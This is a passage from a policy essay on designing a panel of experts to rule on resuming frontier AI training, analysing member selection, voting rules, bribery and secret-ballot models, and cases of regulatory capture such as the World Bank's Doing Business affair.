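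Murphy's ruling offers a solution. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court Order Presses Pause on New ACIP Committee* (2026) explains that he looked for a balance of views within the relevant scientific community, which non-experts could not supply. Candidates should therefore have to show that they understand frontier training or its risks before anyone considers their opinions. The seats should then roughly reflect the division of opinion among qualified people, without guaranteeing equal numbers to the two extremes.

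A survey gives some idea of that division. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about the long-run effects of advanced AI. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, and between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least 10%. Serious worry and serious doubt were therefore both mainstream, but near-certainty of catastrophe was not. Equal seats for people who were 99% sure of danger and people who were 99% sure of safety would have over-represented the first group. (Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts, worried researchers may have been keener to reply, and opinions have had three years to change.)

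A fringe view may turn out to be correct. Its supporters could still submit evidence through public comments, and a new survey every few years would show whether they had persuaded enough peers to deserve a seat.

### Drawing lots

Random selection from a qualified pool would prevent either camp from choosing individual members. If 30% of a large pool belonged to each camp and the other 40% to neither, a draw of fifteen would give one of the camps a majority about 10% of the time. With only three members, the figure would be 43%, which is why litigants before a panel of three American judges depend so much on which judges are drawn.

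A lottery does not correct bias in the pool it draws from. If one camp made up 60% of the pool, it would win a majority of the fifteen seats 79% of the time. The organisers could draw a fixed number from each camp, but someone would have to decide which camp each candidate belonged to, and candidates would have good reason to call themselves neutral. They could instead draw separately from several professions, such as machine learning, computer security, statistics and the safety of aircraft or reactors. The last three include many people who have never needed money from either AI camp, though some would need months of training before they could judge a developer's evidence.

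### Forecasts on the record

Before hearing an application, each member could write down how likely she thinks danger is and how much each possible test result would change her estimate. Suppose she puts danger at 99% and says a pass would be ten times as likely if training were safe as if it were dangerous. If the developer passes, her estimate should fall to about 91% by her own figures. If she still says 99%, her colleagues can ask why. This checks whether she responds to evidence without penalising her for her initial view.

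Some psychological research supports having members rate a test before they know its result. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had people with firm views on the death penalty read research about it. Asking them to be fair did little to reduce their bias, but asking whether they would have judged the same study as highly if it had reached the opposite result reduced it considerably. A member who rates a test in advance doesn't need to imagine the opposite result, because both results are still possible.

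Having members write down what would change their minds is less likely to produce agreement. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which also has funding linked to effective altruism, had 22 people from both sides spend weeks looking for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring their views together. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Neither group moved much, and one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of the gap.

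Some members may say that no available test could change their minds. A member who says this because she dislikes AI companies has a closed mind. But another may have good technical reasons to think that today's tests cannot distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. If the other specialists agree with her, the panel should tell governments that nobody can yet meet the conditions for resuming training. A member who thinks no test could reveal a danger should also have to defend that opinion to the other specialists on technical grounds.

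The staff should keep these statements sealed until after the ruling. Otherwise a camp could press its members to stick to their first numbers, and a developer could learn which members it needed to win over.

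## How the vote is taken and who reviews it

A developer or faction that has failed to shape the panel's membership, evidence or agenda can still try to influence a few members before they vote. How many it needs depends on the voting rule. If it succeeds, outsiders may find out afterwards, but only if someone is assigned to check and the members cannot easily hide what they did.

### How many members it takes

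Suppose a panel of fifteen is considering a weak application. Each independent member favours resuming with probability 0.3 and makes up her mind separately from the others. The developer has steered some members to vote yes whatever the evidence. If s members are steered and the rule requires k votes, the developer still needs k − s votes from the others:

chance of approval = P(at least k − s of the 15 − s independent members vote yes)

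With three steered members and a simple majority, at least five of the other twelve must vote yes, which has a 28% chance of happening. Now suppose the application is strong, so that each independent member favours it with probability 0.8, but a faction has steered some members to vote no. All k yes votes must come from the independent members.

| Steered members | Weak application, steered members vote yes: 8 votes needed | Same, 10 votes needed | Strong application, steered members vote no: 8 votes needed | Same, 10 votes needed |
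|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 3 | 28% | 4% | 93% | 56% |
| 5 | 62% | 15% | 68% | 11% |

A two-thirds rule guards against a bought restart, but it makes a bought blockade cheaper. To have a better than even chance of pushing the weak application through, the developer needs five members under a simple majority and eight under two-thirds. To have a better than even chance of stopping the strong one, the faction needs six members under a simple majority but only four under two-thirds. (The veto in MIRI's draft treaty goes further, since one government can block a ruling alone.)

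The two-thirds rule still looks safer, because a wrongful approval is harder to undo than a wrongful refusal. But a faction with four loyal members would have the same advantage at every vote until their terms ended.

### Members who influence one another

The table's figures hold only if independent members reach their opinions separately, but in practice they would all read the same test results. Suppose the results look good half the time, and each independent member then favours the weak application with probability 0.5. The other half of the time the results look bad, and the probability is 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but with no steered members, the chance of approval by simple majority rises from 5% to 25% because members tend to be wrong together. With five steered members, the chance under the two-thirds rule is 31%, about twice the figure in the table. If the developer could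 also make sure that the results always looked good, the chance would be 62%.

Experts also copy one another. Members of the FDA's drug committees used to vote one after another but later switched to voting simultaneously. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to estimate that about half of the members would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that an average of 9% of votes under the older procedure were cast this way. A developer that had steered the first two voters might therefore gain a third vote without influencing that member directly.

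Simultaneous voting solves only part of the problem, because members still hear each other speak before they vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined meetings between 1997 and 2005 at which an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices split its vote. Even when everyone voted at once, members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, perhaps because the early speakers had already won over most of the others. A resumption panel could draw lots for the speaking order so that a chair could not put her allies first.

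### Paying only for the deciding vote

Buying members' votes may cost very little. Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) shows that an outsider who can reward decisive votes differently from other votes can control a committee at almost no cost, even if every member opposes what the outsider wants.

Suppose all fifteen members think a restart would be a mistake, and each would need $1 million to make up for living with it. Eight votes are enough for approval. The developer privately offers each member $100 for a yes vote, plus $1 million if her vote turns out to be decisive. Each member then considers what her colleagues might do:

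- If six or fewer of them vote yes, the application fails whatever she does, so she gains $100 by voting yes.
- If eight or more vote yes, the application passes whatever she does, and she again gains $100.
- If exactly seven vote yes, her vote decides the matter. The $1 million makes up for the bad outcome, and she is still $100 ahead.

Voting yes is better for each member in every case, so all fifteen vote yes. With fifteen yes votes, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays $1,500 in total. An official who could decide alone would have cost $1 million. Members cannot protect themselves by agreeing to vote no, because each still gains by breaking the agreement.

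The offer works under any voting rule short of unanimity, not just the two-thirds rule. It fails under unanimity only because every member's vote is then decisive. But unanimity also lets a single no vote stop a restart, so a faction that wanted to block one could make the same offer to just two members and pay almost nothing, since neither no vote would be decisive.

Honest members change this calculation. In an earlier draft of the article, Dal Bó noted that if some members refuse all bribes, a large enough supermajority has the same effect as unanimity. Suppose five of the fifteen are incorruptible and vote no. Under the two-thirds rule, the developer needs all the other ten, so each is decisive and the total price is $10 million. If only four are incorruptible, the developer needs just ten of the other eleven, so nobody is decisive and the price falls back to almost nothing.

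The offer depends on members believing that the developer will pay, on no rival bidding against it, and on members caring about the outcome but not about how they themselves vote. But most scientists would probably mind voting against their own judgement. If each needed $200,000 to do so anyway, the developer would have to spend $3 million. The developer must also be able to see how each member voted.

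### Secret ballots

With a secret ballot, the developer sees only whether the panel approved. It can promise money for an approval, but it cannot single out the decisive voter, so it has to pay a bare majority in full. In the example, paying eight members would cost $8 million.

Secrecy also protects corrupt members from the public. In Dal Bó's comparison, people who see a bad approval remove the members who voted for it if the votes are public, and remove the whole committee if they are secret. The price of an approval then depends on how much members want to keep their seats:

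| Value of her seat to each member | Price with public votes | Price with a secret ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Almost nothing | $8 million |
| $200,000 | $3 million | $9.6 million |
| $2 million | $24 million | $24 million |

When members care strongly about keeping their seats, secrecy no longer raises the price of bribing them, and public voting has the advantage that corrupt members lose their seats while honest ones stay. Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy unless the people watching the members are both powerful and well informed. He notes that the European Central Bank, whose members come from different countries, keeps individual votes secret, while the Bank of England and the US Federal Reserve publish theirs. A resumption panel would be more like the European Central Bank, because a member might fear her own government most.

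Other research on secrecy gives mixed advice. Levy (2007), in *Decision making in committees*, modelled members who want to look competent. When outsiders see only the final decision, these members lean towards whatever the voting rule favours, so a supermajority requirement makes them vote against change more often. If secrecy reduced each member's probability of supporting the strong application from 0.8 to 0.7, its chance of getting ten votes would fall from 94% to 72%, even if nobody steered any member. Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023), in *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees*, found in both theory and a laboratory experiment that public votes lead to better decisions when members are strongly biased, and secret votes when they are not. But *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (2015) reports an experiment in which exposing members' behaviour made groups worse at combining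 what each member knew.

A panel with committed camps might therefore decide better in public, but it would also be easier to bribe. One compromise would be to record each vote by name and seal the record, so that only an investigator with a court's permission could open it. A developer could not base payments on a record it never saw. But fifteen people who have argued for months can usually guess how their colleagues voted, and one of them might tell the developer. A secret ballot would then be worse than an open one, because the developer would have this information and the public would not.

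### Aid to a member's country

A government can also reward a member's country without offering the member anything. The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members, each with a veto, and ten temporary members that serve for two years and cannot immediately run again. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid that developing countries received while they held a seat with the aid they received at other times. American aid was 59% higher on average while a country held a seat, or about $16 million a year for a typical country. In the years when newspapers wrote most about the Council, it was almost 170% higher, or about $45 million. In the years with the least coverage, it did not rise.

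Aid rose in the year a country was elected and fell back soon after its term ended, so a lasting change in the country's needs or influence would not explain the pattern. Aid from the UN itself also rose by 8%, mainly through the children's agency UNICEF, which Americans had always led. The United States also punished Yemen by cutting its aid after it refused to vote for the use of force against Iraq.

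Kuziemko and Werker could not show that the money changed any votes. Most resolutions pass unanimously because governments usually find out how others will vote before proposing one, and nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid. *Buying Votes and International Organizations* later examined votes from 1960 to 2015 and reported that the United States rewarded support directly when the country was an ally, and through loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) when American voters were likely to object.

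By one common index of voting power, each temporary member had less than 0.2% of the power on the Council, compared with 19.6% for each permanent member. The United States apparently considered even these votes worth paying for. On a resumption panel of fifteen equal members, each vote would matter much more. Giving ten countries an extra $45 million each would cost $450 million a year, far less than the $10 billion an early restart might be worth to developers. Countries could also be offered advanced chips or a new data centre. A panel member might learn of the offer only when her own government reminded her how much the country needed the chips or the data centre.

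### Reasons, dissents and appeals

Published reasons let outsiders compare a ruling with the agreed criteria, and a dissent points them to possible flaws. Both can undermine a secret ballot, since a signed dissent reveals at least one vote. The EU's Court of Justice, whose judges depend on their governments for reappointment, publishes a single judgment and no dissents. A resumption panel could instead have a staff member write the best case against every ruling, including unanimous ones, so that publishing it would reveal nothing about how anyone voted.

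Appeal judges who know little about AI can still check whether the panel followed its own rules. In the invented Northgate case, any judge could see that one of the two required passes was missing. Judges can also ask whether the panel's reasons make sense. In 1981, the US road safety agency withdrew a rule that would have required cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal in 1983, largely because the agency had never explained why it did not just require airbags. The judges left the technical decisions to the agency, which issued a new rule the following year.

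Court review is limited because the same panel can usually reach the same result again with better reasons. The rules could make each approval take effect only after sixty days and require judges to decide any appeal within that time, so that training does not finish before they rule. Opponents would probably appeal every approval, but they could delay training by no more than two months each time.

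### A second panel

A separate panel could reconsider the whole question. Suppose that two panels of fifteen must both approve by simple majority, and that an interested party can steer five members in all. A developer with a weak application would do best to split those five between the panels, while a faction that wanted to stop a strong application would put them all on one.

| Arrangement | Weak application passes with five steered yes votes | Strong application survives five steered no votes |
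|---|---|---|
| One panel, 8 of 15 votes | 62% | 68% |
| One panel, 10 of 15 votes | 15% | 11% |
| Two panels, 8 of 15 votes on each | 5% | 67% |

On these figures, a second panel protects better against a bought restart than a two-thirds rule does, and it barely helps a blockade. But it requires another fifteen specialists, and it works this well only if the panels reach their views separately. If both use the same test results, as in the earlier example, the weak application's chance of approval rises from 5% to 29%, almost as high as the 31% under a two-thirds rule. The second panel would therefore need to order its own tests.

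American bank supervision shows what can happen when two reviewers take turns and do not have to agree. Under a 1994 law, federal and state supervisors alternate in examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The calendar decides whose turn it is, whatever the bank's condition. This allowed Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, to compare how the two kinds of supervisor rated the same banks under the same rules. (They published the final article in 2014.)

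Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors. State supervisors then undid some of this by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the marks for a bank's management, which leave the most room for judgement. Before the law, many banks had faced both supervisors at once, and having the supervisors take turns made supervision more lenient.

Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the revolving door explained state supervisors' leniency. The supervisors seemed to be protecting the local economy, since they were more lenient when unemployment was high. They also had less money and fewer trained staff than federal supervisors. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, though a weak economy could have contributed to both. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, state supervisors objected to some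 of the data and to the researchers. Two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve system, whose examiners were part of the comparison.

A second panel could be lenient for equally respectable reasons, such as sympathy for a region that depends on a developer's jobs. If the panels took turns, a developer could wait for the one it preferred. Both should therefore examine the same application at the same time, and neither should be able to overturn the other's refusal.

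### China's ranking at the World Bank

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In autumn 2017 the draft ranked China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase with its member governments, including China, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained that the ranking did not reflect their reforms.

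Lawyers at WilmerHale, a firm the Bank had hired, reconstructed what happened next (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*). On 16 October 2017, the managers of *Doing Business 2018* approved it for printing with China in 85th place. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked how China's position could improve and had staff calculate the effect of adding Hong Kong's data, which would have lifted China to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff also considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same method would have raised other countries too.

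According to the lawyers, Georgieva's adviser Simeon Djankov then worked with the report's managers to find figures to change. The managers looked for figures that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed with the least damage to the rest of the report. They changed three, on starting a business, lenders' legal rights and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, and it again ranked 78th in the published report.

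At least one of the changes was defensible by itself, since experts disagreed about the Chinese lending law. A reviewer who read only the published reasons might well have accepted it. The changes were recognizable as manipulation because managers had reopened the data after approving the report, to reach a better rank. A resumption panel could guard against this with a permanent log of every change to a finding, including who made it, when and why.

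The lawyers found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes and did not accuse Chinese officials of acting improperly. Georgieva, who had led the IMF since 2019, said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (IMF 2021). The affair therefore does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture by China. If the lawyers were right, it was politicization by the Bank's own leaders, who wanted to keep an important government content.

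Staff had known about the changes from the start. They told the lawyers they could not challenge the president or chief executive without risking their jobs. By 2019 Djankov was in charge of the department, and the lawyers found that he got staff to alter the figures for Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan. Many staff feared he would punish anyone who complained, and they took their concerns to senior managers only after he had left.

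The World Bank (2021) dates the first internal report of irregularities to June 2020. According to the World Bank's *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020), management paused the next edition and in December published corrections for four countries, along with a check by the Bank's internal auditors. These reviews identified the wrong figures, and WilmerHale investigated who had changed them and why. Its lawyers collected about five million documents, read 80,000 of them and interviewed more than three dozen people. They could not recover data from staff members' phones because the Bank erased each phone when its user left or got a new one.

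The Bank's board released the findings in September 2021, almost four years after the change to China's ranking, and the Bank discontinued the report the same day. An investigation that slow would come too late to stop a training run, though it could still end a career or clear someone's name.

### A board for a government AI project

The most relevant proposal for AI comes from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), which considers what should happen if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Under this proposal, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run at once, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A board of civilian technical experts would have the final say on resuming.

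To restart training, the project's technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Those who wanted to continue would bear the burden of proof. Resuming after a pause would need a supermajority, as would other grave decisions, while a simple majority would suffice for minor and reversible matters such as a new testing method. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely.

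She suggests appointing the board roughly as the body that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites is appointed. That body has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Five is a small number for a supermajority rule. If approval took four votes and each member independently favoured a strong application with probability 0.8, it would pass 74% of the time. If one member were steered into voting no, that would fall to 41%, and two such votes would block it.

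The proposal also divides the work of review. A risk monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage but would not decide whether to proceed, so it would have less reason to adjust its estimate to suit the decision. An internal audit team, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its own rules. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel of three people outside their chain of command, through a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous, and could appeal if they lost.

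All of these reviewers would work within one government, which would also own the project they were reviewing. The board would get its authority from an act of Congress, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* a president could probably dismiss its members, so it would be less protected against the White House than against developers.

### Who could capture the reviewers

The same few organisations could supply both the decision-makers and the people who check them. For the board, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests candidates from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, all of which study AI safety. She expects the audit team to recruit from a similar pool. An auditor might then have to judge a former colleague, or someone with the same convictions and funder. Hastings-Woodhouse also recommends including people with experience in other dangerous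 industries, who would have fewer such ties.

Reviewers may also answer to interested governments. After WilmerHale's report, the IMF's board, whose 24 members represent the IMF's member countries, had to decide whether Georgieva could stay in her post. European governments wanted a quick resolution before that week's annual meetings, while Washington remained wary of her (BusinessLIVE, *IMF board backs Kristalina Georgieva but US is still wary*, 2021). The board said its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and it expressed full confidence in her (Kurtenbach, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*, 2021). The evidence was disputed, so this may have been an honest judgement, but a political bargain would have produced much the same statement, and outsiders could not tell which it was. The IMF then examined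 its own safeguards for data integrity, and its board and management issued a statement on the results in June 2022 (IMF, 2022).

WilmerHale had its own conflict of interest, because the Bank it was investigating paid its fees. It still produced a damaging report, though it may have helped that Kim, Georgieva and Djankov had all left the Bank by then. A firm that depended on a sitting chair for its next contract might be more cautious, so the founders of a resumption panel should have someone outside the panel choose and pay the investigator.

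Limiting what any reviewer can do would help more than adding a second layer of reviewers, which could be captured too. If reviewers could send a ruling back but never approve training themselves, a developer that captured one would gain only her silence, and a faction that captured one could only cause a delay, which a deadline would keep short. Several reviewers with different appointers and funders would also be harder to silence. If three reviewers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a corrupt ruling, the chance that at least one would do so would be 88%. Silencing one would reduce that only to 75%.

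WilmerHale also suggested opening the data behind *Doing Business* to outside researchers. A resumption panel could not do this immediately without exposing developers' training methods, but it could publish its files after a few years, when those methods would be outdated. That would be too late to stop a bad ruling, but members would know when they voted that outside researchers would eventually check their work.
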